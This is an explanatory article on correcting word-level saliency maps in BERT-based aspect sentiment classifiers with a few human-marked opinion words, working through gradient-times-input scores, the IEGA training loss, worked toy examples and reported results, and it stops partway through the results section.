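# Correcting word-level saliency in sentiment classifiers with a few human-labelled examples

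## What is word-level saliency, and why would it need correcting?

A sentiment classifier is a program that assigns a label such as positive, negative or neutral to a piece of text. Most of these programs are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the program labelled a particular review negative. Word-level saliency partly explains the label by giving each word of the input a score that measures how strongly the model's output depends on it. Software usually displays the scores as shading over the text, and the shaded text is called a saliency map.

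A classifier can output the right label while its saliency map highlights words like "is" and "of". In *Tell Model Where to Attend*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed a method called gradient correction. People mark the opinion words in a small share of the training sentences, and an extra term in the training objective pushes the saliency scores towards those words. Whether this corrects the classifier or only the map depends on what the scores measure.

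### From a sentence to a label

*Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Wagner and Foster, 2023) gives this example of a restaurant review: "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired". Neural networks compute with numbers, so a neural sentiment classifier first replaces each word with a word embedding, a list of numbers that it learned during training. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings.

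The classifier in most of this research is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It is small and old by current standards, but researchers still build on it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, with rare words split into several pieces. Each piece has its own embedding, to which the model adds one vector for the piece's position and another for which text it belongs to, since the input can consist of two texts. In the smaller of the two original versions, each vector holds 768 numbers, and twelve layers then mix information between positions. By the last layer, the vector at "love" also contains some information about "but" and "service".

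BERT learns general English by predicting hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. To turn it into a sentiment classifier, a developer adds one output layer and continues training the whole network on labelled reviews, a step known as fine-tuning. The output layer's only input is the final vector of a special marker placed at the start of every text. It uses that vector to compute a score for each label, but the scores don't show which words mattered.

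### One number per word

The classifier gives the label "positive" a score *f*. If one of the 768 numbers in the embedding of "love" changes slightly, *f* changes a little too. The ratio of the change in *f* to the change in that number, as the latter approaches zero, is a partial derivative. The 768 partial derivatives together form the gradient of *f* with respect to that word's embedding. Computing gradients takes little computation, since one forward and one backward pass produce them for every word in the sentence.

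A gradient is still a list of 768 numbers, and a map needs one number per word. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives two common ways to get there. Write xᵢ for the embedding of word *i* and gᵢ for its gradient:

- gradient norm: ‖gᵢ‖ = √(Σₖ gᵢₖ²)
- gradient times input: gᵢ · xᵢ = Σₖ gᵢₖ xᵢₖ

The two can rank words in opposite orders. Here is a toy case with invented embeddings of two numbers each:

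| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| is | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.6, −0.4) | 0.72 | −0.06 |

The gradient norm ranks "is" above "love", while gradient times input gives "love" a much higher score and "is" almost none. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) explains the difference by separating sensitivity from saliency. The norm measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the embedding changed. Gradient times input estimates saliency, which is how much the word's actual embedding contributes to this prediction. If *f* were a straight-line function of the embedding, gᵢ · xᵢ would exactly equal the drop in *f* from replacing the embedding with zeros.

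Neural networks are nonlinear, so the gradient can be a poor estimate of a word's importance. Once a network has fitted its data well, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing even at words that matter, a problem called saturation. The integrated gradients method addresses this by averaging the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real one. LIME, which doesn't use gradients, masks random subsets of the words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights serve as the word scores.

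Cheng and colleagues take the absolute value of gradient times input for each word and divide it by the total for the sentence, so that each word gets a share. This makes maps easy to compare, but it removes the sign, which shows whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. If the classifier outputs "negative" for the service in the example sentence, "love" may well score high because it pushes the classifier towards "positive".

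*Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) points out that gradient scores are themselves differentiable with respect to the model's parameters. The whole method relies on this property, because it lets a developer put the scores into the training objective and optimise them.

Even a perfect set of scores would miss much of how words combine to give a phrase its meaning. "Leaves much to be desired" is a complaint, but none of its words is negative alone, and "desired" sounds like praise. Bastings and Filippova accept a set of per-word weights as an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

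### One sentence, two opinions

The restaurant reviewer likes the location and dislikes the service, so a single label for the sentence would leave out one of these opinions. Aspect-based sentiment classification instead predicts the sentiment towards one aspect at a time, where an aspect is the thing the sentiment is about. The classifier receives the sentence and an aspect, and should output positive for the location and negative for the service.

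An opinion word expresses the sentiment towards a given aspect. "Love" is the opinion word for the location but a distraction for the service, so a good saliency map would shade it for the location and leave it pale for the service. Sometimes the same word has different effects for different aspects. In one product comparison in *XAI-enhanced Comparative Opinion Mining via Aspect-based Scoring and Semantic Reasoning* (2026), "beautiful" had a negative effect on the model's output when the aspect was taste, since people seldom describe a taste that way.

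Standard test data is a weak check on whether a classifier handles this. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, found that in the most widely used collection of laptop and restaurant reviews, all aspects in the sentence share one sentiment in 83.9% of the laptop test items and 79.6% of the restaurant items. On those items, a classifier can rely on the wrong opinion word and still be right. They also trained a version of BERT that never receives the aspect. It scored 73.04% on laptops and 80.62% on restaurants, only a few points below the 77.59% and 83.04% scored by a BERT that does.

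Xing and colleagues then rewrote the test sentences. They reversed the opinion on the target aspect ("Terrible burgers, but crispy fries"), reversed the opinions on the other aspects, or appended new aspects with the opposite sentiment. A classifier scored only if it got the original and all its variants right. BERT fell to 50.94% on laptops and 54.82% on restaurants, and the version without the aspect fell to 17.40% and 10.89%. Some of that fall comes from the stricter scoring. But on the sentences with a reversed target opinion alone, BERT still dropped from 83.05% to 65.02% on laptops and from 90.07% to 63.00% on restaurants. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses the right words, which is a large part of why people want saliency maps.

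### Where the scores actually fall

Cheng and colleagues motivate their method with a laptop review whose author is "fully satisfied" with the computer's performance. They found that the gradients of a standard BERT classifier for aspects were concentrated on "say", "I", "of" and "is", with little on "satisfied". They picked this single sentence to make a point.

Broader counts exist for film reviews, where the classifier predicts one overall sentiment rather than the sentiment towards a particular aspect. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) applied a dozen attribution methods to a BERT classifier and compared the three highest-scoring words in each sentence with human-checked marks. The comparison used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances the share of selected words that were marked against the share of marked words that were selected. Choosing words at random scored 0.258. Integrated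 gradients scored 0.287, with a margin of error that included the random score. LIME scored 0.347, the best method scored 0.350, and four methods did worse than chance. Mihaila counted only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the saliency maps were doubtful even where the label was right.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with integrated gradients consistently giving high scores to adjectives, negations and intensifiers, including "wonderful" and "engaging" in one positive review. This finding comes from inspecting pictures of the maps without counting how often the pattern held. The two results may be compatible, because "wonderful" can score near the top of a map even when the other high-scoring words are ones no annotator would pick.

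### The masking study

The most careful evidence on aspects comes from Wagner and Foster. They fine-tuned BERT on English laptop and restaurant reviews from a 2016 shared task, giving it a question about the aspect followed by the review sentence. They trained twelve classifiers with different random seeds to reduce the effect of chance. For comparison, they used annotations from *Sentiment Expression Boundaries in Sentiment Polarity Classification*, for which Kaljahi and Foster (2018) hand-marked the stretch of words expressing the sentiment towards each aspect in the same sentences.

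Wagner and Foster scored every word in two ways, with LIME and with a variant of gradient times input, and kept the top quarter, half or three quarters of each sentence. The words they kept agreed poorly with the hand-marked expressions. With function words such as "the" left out, selecting every word in the sentence gives an F1 of 60.6 out of 100. Both methods beat that figure only slightly, and not in all twelve runs.

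Part of the mismatch arises because marked expressions vary greatly in length, while the methods always select a fixed fraction. When Wagner and Foster used whichever length agreed best with the marks in each sentence, F1 rose to 81.1 for the gradient method and 84.2 for LIME. These scores are generous, since using the marks to choose the length would help a random ranking too. The marked expressions are also less scattered, with 82.4% forming one unbroken stretch, compared with 8.3% of the gradient selections at half length. The gradient method also often selected words outside the marked expressions, such as "food", "laptop" and "service", which a classifier may need in order to find the opinion about the aspect.

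They also tested how useful the marked expressions are to a classifier. For each row below, they masked words in both the training and test sentences and trained new classifiers on the masked training sentences, so that no classifier was tested on a kind of input it hadn't been trained on.

| Words left in the review sentence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 84.6 |
| Only the expression for the given aspect | 90.1 |
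| Only the expressions for all aspects | 87.5 |
| All except the expression for the given aspect | 78.1 |
| All except the expressions for all aspects | 72.8 |
| None | 69.3 |

Accuracy rose by 5.5 points when the classifier was given only the relevant expression. Wagner and Foster conclude that the ordinary classifier does not make full use of these expressions. The 78.1% in the fourth row supports this. Without the relevant expression, the classifier still does much better than with no words at all, but most of that advantage disappears when the other aspects' expressions are also removed. So opinions about the price help it guess the opinion about the food, an approach that fails when a reviewer loves the location but dislikes the service.

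The gain to 90.1% is best read as an upper limit on what better focus could bring, because a person had already located the right words in every test sentence, which is a good part of the task. Masking also gives away a small number of answers. 3.4% of the test items contain no marked expression because they express no opinion, and a fully masked sentence is a strong cue that the answer is neutral.

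### Asking annotators why

The idea of training on such marks is older than BERT. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) observed that annotators give a learning algorithm the right answer but never the reason for it. They proposed that annotators also highlight the words that justify the label, and they called these highlights rationales. For a positive film review, annotators were asked to mark words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film. They did not have to mark every example and could skim the plot summary.

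Their classifier was a support vector machine, which here learns one weight per vocabulary word and adds up the weights of the words present. For each rationale, they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. For a positive review, the constraint was w · x − w · v ≥ μ, where *w* is the list of weights, *x* the original, *v* the copy and μ a margin. Exceptions were allowed but penalised. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. With rationales on only half of the reviews, it reached 91.7%.

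Three of the four annotators who were timed took roughly twice as long to give a label with rationales as to give the label alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. The annotators also differed in what they marked. Their averages ranged from about 5 to about 11 rationales per review, and only 42% of the phrases marked by the more thorough of two paid students overlapped with the other student's marks. In a few cases, one annotator marked a phrase as a reason for "positive" that another had marked as a reason for "negative".

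Zaidan and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the rationale phrases alone did worse than one trained on reviews with the rationales cut out. This seems to conflict with Wagner and Foster's masking study, but Wagner and Foster also masked the test sentences, whereas Zaidan and colleagues tested on complete reviews. A model trained only on opinion words hasn't been trained to ignore other words, which is an argument for using rationales as hints alongside the full text.

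### Plausible and faithful

If annotators mark "leaves much to be desired" and the map shades "is", the classifier may really depend on "is", or the map may be a bad measurement of a classifier that depends on the right words. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides two terms for discussing this problem. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in work with rationales means how well it agrees with what people marked. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did.

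A saliency map can easily be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose the restaurant reviewer had added "3 / 10" at the end. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learned to rely on such ratings and largely ignore the rest of the text. For such a classifier, a map that shades "leaves much to be desired" is plausible but unfaithful. A map that shades only "3 / 10" is faithful, though someone looking for opinion words would call it wrong. A developer needs the faithful map because it exposes the shortcut.

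So agreement with rationales can measure only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input, rather than whether it is faithful. Researchers have devised indirect tests of faithfulness, but these rest on different assumptions and can give different answers. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

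One of the better tests of a saliency method is to plant a shortcut in the training data. Bastings and colleagues added artificial tokens that determined the label to review datasets, and trained classifiers on the mixed data. These classifiers were almost always right on test sentences containing the tokens, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance. The classifiers were therefore relying on the planted tokens, and a faithful method should rank those tokens highest. For BERT, the gradient norm ranked between 87% and 100% of them at the top, depending on the dataset and the type of shortcut, while gradient times input ranked between 29% and 59% there. Gradient times input did much better with an LSTM, an older type of network, and was perfect when the shortcut was a single token.

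That is a problem because gradient times input on BERT is the score that Cheng and colleagues set out to correct. Wagner and Foster found that a gradient score does pick out useful words. Classifiers that received only the top quarter of words by this score reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for a random quarter and 82.6% for the quarter chosen by LIME. But Wagner and Foster's score multiplies gradient and embedding element by element and takes the norm of the result, whereas the plain dot product lets positive and negative terms cancel. This may account for some of the difference. A developer who sees BERT's gradient times input highlight "say" and "of" cannot yet tell whether the classifier or the score is at fault.

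## How does gradient correction work, step by step?

Gradient correction assumes that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behaviour, training the explanation to match what people know should change the behaviour too. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) state this premise in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Cheng and colleagues apply it to aspect-based sentiment classification with their "Interpretation-Enhanced Gradient-based framework" (IEGA). IEGA works with any classifier whose gradients a developer can compute, and it changes only the training loss.

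### The extra loss

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises a classification loss, L_c = −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. This loss is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows as p falls. IEGA adds a second loss for sentences with marked opinion words. One training step on such a sentence goes like this:

1. The classifier processes the sentence and the aspect, and outputs a probability for each label.
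2. A backward pass computes the gradient gᵢ with respect to the embedding xᵢ of every word.
3. Each word gets the score sᵢ = |gᵢ · xᵢ|.
4. Dividing by the sentence total S = Σⱼ sⱼ turns the scores into shares, αᵢ = sᵢ / S, which add up to 1.
5. The marked words' shares add up to A = Σᵢ yᵢαᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other. The correction loss is L_g = −A.
6. The optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to reduce L = L_c + λL_g, with the weight λ fixed at 0.01.

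Each set of marks applies to one sentence paired with one aspect, so the restaurant review from the previous section can appear twice in the training data, with "love" marked for the location but not for the service.

In a sentence without marks, every yᵢ is 0, so L_g is 0 and only the classification loss remains. A developer can therefore mix marked and unmarked sentences freely. The smallest share of marked training examples that Cheng and colleagues tried was 10% (about 150), or about three in an average batch of 32. After training, the classifier needs no marks and runs exactly as an uncorrected one would.

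Cheng and colleagues justify using gradients by considering a small shift, of distance ε, in a word's embedding. To a first approximation, this changes the loss by at most ε‖gᵢ‖, so words with a large gradient norm can affect the prediction most. This argument supports using the gradient norm, but the score they train is gradient times input, which can rank the words differently.

### Which way the loss pushes

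Write M for the total score of the marked words, so that A = M/S. If the score of word k rises slightly, S rises by the same amount, and M rises too if the word is marked. The quotient rule then gives

∂A/∂sₖ = (yₖS − M)/S² = (yₖ − A)/S.

For a marked word this equals (1 − A)/S, which is positive unless A is 1. For an unmarked word it equals −A/S, which is negative unless A is 0. Reducing L_g therefore pushes the marked words' scores up and all the others down. The same parameters produce all the scores, so a training step can't set each one separately and follows these directions only roughly.

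L_g pushes down the saliency of every unmarked word equally, whether it is "is", the aspect word "food", or a "not" that the annotator forgot to mark. L_g reaches its minimum when A = 1 and no unmarked word has any saliency. That would probably make a bad classifier, since it may need the word "food" to find the opinion about the food. L_g also doesn't depend on how saliency is divided among the marked words. If someone marks "leaves much to be desired", the classifier can minimize L_g by putting all the saliency on "desired".

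Ross and colleagues considered raising the gradients of relevant inputs but chose to shrink those of irrelevant inputs, partly because nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be. IEGA avoids this problem by using shares of the gradient instead of absolute sizes. Multiplying all the gradients in a sentence by the same number leaves A unchanged, so the network can't reduce L_g by scaling them all up. Their other reason was saturation, which still applies to IEGA because A becomes a ratio of tiny numbers once the classifier is confident.

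The weight of 0.01 looks very small. Since A lies between 0 and 1, L_g lies between −1 and 0, and the correction can change a sentence's total loss by at most 0.01. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over three labels has a classification loss of about 1.10, and this loss falls to 0.01 only when p reaches about 99%. The classification loss in IEGA therefore dominates for most of training. Ross and colleagues, whose extra loss has a different form, chose its weight so that the two terms had similar magnitudes. Cheng and colleagues report no results for other weights.

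An alternative to −A is −log A, which has the same form as the classification loss. Its derivative is the derivative of −A multiplied by 1/A, so it pushes much harder when the marked words have little saliency. The table gives the upward push on a marked word's score when S = 1.

| Share on marked words (A) | Push from −A | Push from −log A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
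| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

With −log A, the sentences with the worst maps would get most of the correction. But −log A has no upper limit, so a few badly marked sentences could have a large effect on training, whereas −A caps each sentence's influence.

How much this matters depends on A's starting value, which is low in the "fully satisfied" example. However, *Learning Intrinsic Dimension via Information Bottleneck for Explainable Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports considerably larger gradient values for opinion words than for words in general in the same kind of BERT classifier. Even so, A can be small. If one opinion word in a 20-word sentence has twice the score of every other word, its share is only 2/21, or about 0.10.

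### A classifier with two parameters

A small made-up classifier shows how a loss on saliency can change predictions. Each word has an embedding of two numbers: food = (1, 0), superb = (0, 1) and awful = (0, −1). The classifier adds up the embeddings of the words in the text and takes the dot product with its only parameters, v = (0.6, 0.4). The result is a logit, a raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. A logit above zero means "positive".

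The gradient of the logit with respect to any word's embedding is v, so in "food superb" the score of "food" is 0.6 and the score of "superb" is 0.4. If the annotator marked "superb", A = 0.4. The classifier labels this text correctly but relies more on "food" than on "superb". It mislabels "food awful", with a logit of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.

We now take one gradient step of size 0.5 on L_g alone, using only "food superb". Since S = 1, the derivative of A is −0.4 with respect to the score of "food" and +0.6 with respect to the score of "superb". These scores are the two entries of v, so the step lowers the first entry by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.3.

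| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| v | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.7) |
| Share on "superb" (A) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Logit of "food superb" | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Logit of "food awful" | +0.2 (wrong) | −0.3 (right) |

The classifier now labels "food awful" correctly without having trained on it. This works because "superb" and "awful" lie in opposite directions on the same axis, so a larger second entry in v strengthens the effect of both words. In BERT, a correction for one opinion word may not carry over to another.

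The classification loss could not have made this change from the same example, because the label marks the text as positive without indicating which word makes it so. Both words occur once in "food superb", so a step of size 0.5 on L_c raises both entries of v by 0.13. The logit of "food awful" depends on the difference between the entries, so it stays at +0.2 however long training continues.

The step on L_g alone makes the correction look faster than it is. With both losses and L_g at its actual weight of 0.01, the first step lowers the logit of "food awful" by only 0.005, and the logit takes about 150 steps to drop below zero. The small weight is enough here because the classification loss is the same whichever of the two words the model relies on. If "food" helped to predict the labels in the training data, the classification loss would work against the correction, and 0.01 might be too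 small.

Suppose instead that v had started at (0.6, −0.4), so that "superb" counted as a negative word. Its score would still be 0.4, because IEGA takes the absolute value. The same step on L_g would then move v to (0.4, −0.7), and the logit of "food superb" would fall from +0.2 to −0.3, making a correct prediction wrong. L_g increases the influence of marked words whether they raise or lower the logit. The classifier has to learn the direction from the labels, which is a good reason to keep the classification loss dominant.

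### Gradient of what?

In the formula for gᵢ, Cheng and colleagues set the gradient of the loss equal to the gradient of the classifier's output. The two gradients are not equal, but whether the difference affects the shares depends on what "output" means.

If it means the probability of the correct label, the shares are identical. The chain rule gives ∇L_c = −(1/p)∇p (Lerma and Lucas, 2023, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*). Taking absolute values removes the minus sign, and dividing by S cancels 1/p because it is the same for every word in the sentence.

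If it means the logit of the correct label, they generally differ. A classifier with three labels has three logits, and the probabilities depend on the differences between them. Lerma and Lucas show that the gradient of the loss combines the gradients of all the logits:

∇L_c = −Σ_c (t_c − p_c)∇z_c,

where z_c is the logit of label c, p_c its probability, and t_c is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. In another invented example, "food superb" has the correct label "positive", and each word adds the following amounts to the logits.

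| Word | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Share from the positive logit | Share from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| superb | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The word "food" raises all three logits equally, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The loss gradient gives it a score of zero, while the gradient of the positive logit ranks it as high as "superb".

This would be a serious problem for training on the logit version. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the probabilities or the loss gradients. In the table, a network could subtract 1 from each of the three contributions of "food". The share of "superb" computed from the logit would rise from 0.5 to 1,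 and L_g would reach its minimum, without any change in the predictions. It is therefore better to implement IEGA with the loss or the probability. A classifier with a single logit, like the miniature one above, doesn't have this problem, because the probability depends on that logit alone.

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) compared word scores computed from the loss with scores computed from the top prediction. The classifiers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the test was how well the word scores for an English sentence correlated with those for its translations. For gradient times input, combining the dimensions with a norm gave a correlation of 0.72 in both cases. Averaging the dimensions, which gives the signed dot product divided by a constant, gave only 0.06 and 0.08. How the 768 numbers were combined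 into one therefore mattered far more than the choice between loss and prediction. The paper did not test the absolute value of the dot product, which is IEGA's score, but the low correlations for the signed version are not encouraging.

### Training through a gradient

The optimiser needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter θ. Since L_g is built from gradients, its derivative contains second derivatives of the form ∂²L_c/∂θ∂xᵢ, which describe how a word's gradient changes with a parameter. These second derivatives are easy to overlook in the miniature classifier, where the gradient of the logit is just v, but in BERT a word's gradient depends on parameters in all twelve layers.

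The software doesn't have to write out all these second derivatives, which would be far too many to store. The first backward pass is a sequence of multiplications and additions, like the forward pass, so the software can run another backward pass through it. This is called double backpropagation. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes it as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep, made by joining the backward pass to the end of the forward pass.

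Etmann also counts the large linear operations in a training step. For a network of L layers with one such operation per layer, a normal step takes 2L − 1. Adding a term based on the gradient of the loss raises this to 4L − 1, and adding one based on the gradient of some other output raises it to 5L − 2, because the software can reuse fewer intermediate results. With twelve layers, the totals are 23, 47 and 58. These figures are only a rough guide for BERT, where each layer contains several linear operations as well as attention, the mechanism that mixes information between positions. They suggest that training on a marked sentence takes about twice as much computation as training on an unmarked one, and that the loss gradient requires less computation than the alternative as well as being safer. If a tenth of the sentences are marked and the software skips the extra work for the rest, total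 training time should rise by roughly a tenth.

To differentiate a derivative again, PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, needs a record of how it computed that derivative. The create_graph option keeps this record, but it is off by default. Without it, PyTorch would treat the gᵢ in |gᵢ · xᵢ| as a constant, and L_g could act only through the embedding xᵢ. Training might still run without an error, but the correction would not change the twelve layers above the embeddings.

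Fast versions of attention are another obstacle. In the PyTorch forum thread *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, a user reported that training code with second derivatives ran in version 1.13 but failed in version 2.1, which lacked the second derivative of a fused attention routine. Another user worked around this by writing attention with plain matrix operations. That is slower and needs more memory, because the software then stores tables with one entry for every pair of positions. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) report in *FlashBoB* that standard PyTorch ran out of memory at 8,192 positions when it differentiated twice through a single attention layer on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. Their algorithm avoids storing the tables and reached 262,144 positions. BERT accepts at most 512 positions, which makes each table 256 times smaller than at 8,192, so memory is unlikely to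 limit gradient correction on reviews.

Training can also avoid double backpropagation by using finite differences. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) uses them to estimate a penalty on large input gradients in image classifiers. The method shifts the input slightly in a fixed direction, computes the loss again, and divides the change in loss by the size of the shift. Training then needs only two ordinary backward passes. This was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on small networks for handwritten digits and about 50% faster on larger ones for colour photographs. A developer could adapt the method to L_g by shifting the embeddings in the direction in which L_g changes fastest with the gradients, though this would introduce a small approximation error.

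### From word pieces to words

People mark whole words, but BERT's gradients give a score for each word piece. Cheng and colleagues define their scores over words and do not specify how they combine the pieces. Other researchers have used several rules:

- Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, give a word the highest score among its pieces.
- *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) uses the mean, and leaves out punctuation.
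- *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) uses the sum. The scores there are SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the pieces so that the parts add up to the whole, and summing preserves this property.

These rules can give quite different values of A for the same network. Suppose BERT splits the marked word "overpriced" into three pieces with gradient-times-input scores of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, and the only other word is "food", with a score of 0.4.

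| Rule | Score of "overpriced" | A |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Highest absolute value | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The absolute value of the sum best matches what gradient times input estimates, since the sum approximates the effect of setting all three pieces to zero at once. The sum of absolute values is the simplest rule to implement, because a developer can copy the mark to every piece of the word, as Mihaila does to train a separate explanation network, and then compute L_g over pieces without merging them. But this rule favours words with many pieces, which can get a large share even if each piece has a modest score. Taking the highest value avoids that, but then the upward push reaches only the highest-scoring piece.

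BERT's input contains positions that are not words of the sentence, such as the start marker and, in the version Cheng and colleagues use, a separate copy of the aspect after the sentence. Their total S includes only the words of the sentence. If an implementation follows that definition, influence that shifts to the marker or the copied aspect doesn't count against A, so a classifier could reach a high A while still relying heavily on positions that the saliency map leaves out.

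## What happened when gradient correction was tried on restaurant and laptop reviews?

A loss that fixes a two-parameter classifier may do little in a network the size of BERT. Cheng and colleagues tested IEGA on four sets of English reviews, one of laptops (Lap14) and three of restaurants (Res14, Res15 and Res16). They measured whether the saliency maps improved, whether the classifier labelled more aspects correctly, and whether it handled rewritten reviews better. Nearly every score went up, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from the correction, because an ordinary BERT classifier in the same group's next paper does better than the corrected one on two of the four datasets.

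### The data and the two classifiers

A group led by Zhifang Fan had already marked the opinion words for each aspect in these reviews, so Cheng and colleagues could test different amounts of annotation by using the marks for 10, 20, 50 or 100% of the training examples. *Latent Opinions Transfer Network for Target-Oriented Opinion Words Extraction* (2020) gives 1,634 training aspects for the laptop set (Lap14) and 2,643, 1,076 and 1,512 for the restaurant sets (Res14, Res15 and Res16). Using 10% therefore means between 108 and 264 marked examples. Cheng and colleagues mention "about 150", which fits Lap14 and Res16.

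The collection leaves out aspects with no opinion words. That removes many neutral items and probably makes the task easier, which may be why plain BERT reaches 89.34% on Res14 here but 83.04% on the fuller restaurant data that Xing and colleagues used.

Cheng and colleagues applied the correction to two classifiers, BERT-SPC and RGAT-BERT. BERT-SPC is a BERT model that takes the sentence and the aspect as its two input texts. RGAT-BERT adds a network that passes information along the grammatical links between words, which can connect an aspect to an opinion word several words away.

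### Four measures of a saliency map

Two of the measures compare the map with the human marks, and the other two feed altered sentences to the classifier:

- **Hit rate** is the share of test items in which a marked opinion word is among the highest-scoring words.
- **Mean reciprocal rank** is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the highest-scoring marked word. If "say", "I", "of" and "is" all outrank "satisfied", then r is 5 and the item contributes 0.2.
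- **AOPC**, short for area over the perturbation curve, is the accuracy that the classifier loses when it has to do without the top-scoring words.
- **Post-hoc accuracy** is the classifier's accuracy when it receives only the top-scoring words.

Cheng and colleagues used the top five words, roughly a quarter of a typical sentence. They present hit rate and reciprocal rank as measures of faithfulness, but both measure agreement with human marks, which is plausibility. IEGA's extra loss also trains the classifier directly for this agreement. A rise on unseen test sentences still indicates that the classifier has learned to put saliency on opinion words in general.

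Only AOPC and post-hoc accuracy compare the map with the classifier's behaviour, and the two can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that two explanations of the same prediction can rank in opposite order depending on whether the test deletes the selected words or keeps only those words. Suppose a reviewer calls the food "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for the classifier to output "positive". A map that highlights only "superb" passes the test that keeps only that word but fails the test that deletes it.

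Cheng and colleagues also changed the usual definitions. *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) defines AOPC as the drop in the probability of the predicted label, and post-hoc accuracy as the share of texts for which the top words alone lead to the same prediction as the full text. Cheng and colleagues use accuracy and the correct label instead. If a classifier wrongly outputs "neutral" for a full review but correctly outputs "positive" for its five top words, their post-hoc accuracy counts a success, even though the five words failed to reproduce the prediction they are supposed to explain. A classifier that becomes more accurate can therefore score better on this measure without a more faithful saliency map.

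### Better maps from 10% of the marks

Cheng and colleagues show hit rate and reciprocal rank only in a chart, in which both are higher with the correction for both classifiers. For post-hoc accuracy they give figures at every budget:

| Classifier and dataset | No marks | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-SPC, Lap14 | 33.70 | 42.18 | 42.38 | 55.67 | 59.73 |
| BERT-SPC, Res14 | 56.87 | 69.18 | 74.17 | 75.29 | 76.12 |
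| BERT-SPC, Res15 | 64.84 | 70.78 | 71.98 | 73.50 | 74.65 |
| BERT-SPC, Res16 | 65.44 | 75.49 | 76.27 | 78.17 | 79.82 |
| RGAT-BERT, Lap14 | 54.38 | 66.52 | 67.89 | 72.59 | 72.80 |
| RGAT-BERT, Res14 | 51.64 | 63.29 | 68.82 | 73.29 | 75.65 |
| RGAT-BERT, Res15 | 64.51 | 72.98 | 77.89 | 81.33 | 82.95 |
| RGAT-BERT, Res16 | 71.05 | 80.04 | 80.70 | 83.11 | 85.09 |

The first 10% of the marks adds between 5.9 and 12.3 points. In seven of the eight rows, that is between 46% and 70% of the gain from marking everything. The exception is BERT-SPC on laptops, which gains 8.5 points from the first 10%, almost nothing from the next 10%, and then 13 points between 20% and 50%. That jump could be real or an accident of one training run. Cheng and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so it is unclear which.

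The gains look less impressive when compared with a classifier that always answers "positive". *Boundary-Driven Table-Filling with Cross-Granularity Contrastive Learning for Aspect Sentiment Triplet Extraction* (2025) gives label counts for a related version of the same test sets, in which an aspect counts once for each of its opinion phrases. Positive labels make up about 67% of the laptop set and 78%, 65% and 79% of the restaurant sets. Such a classifier would therefore score about twice as high on laptops as uncorrected BERT-SPC does from five words. It would also beat the fully corrected BERT-SPC on laptops, and probably on Res14.

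This is probably because BERT was fine-tuned on complete sentences, which are very different from five loose words. Post-hoc accuracy can be low because the map highlights the wrong words or because the classifier can't handle fragments, so a correction that helps with fragments would also raise the score.

AOPC also rises in every row:

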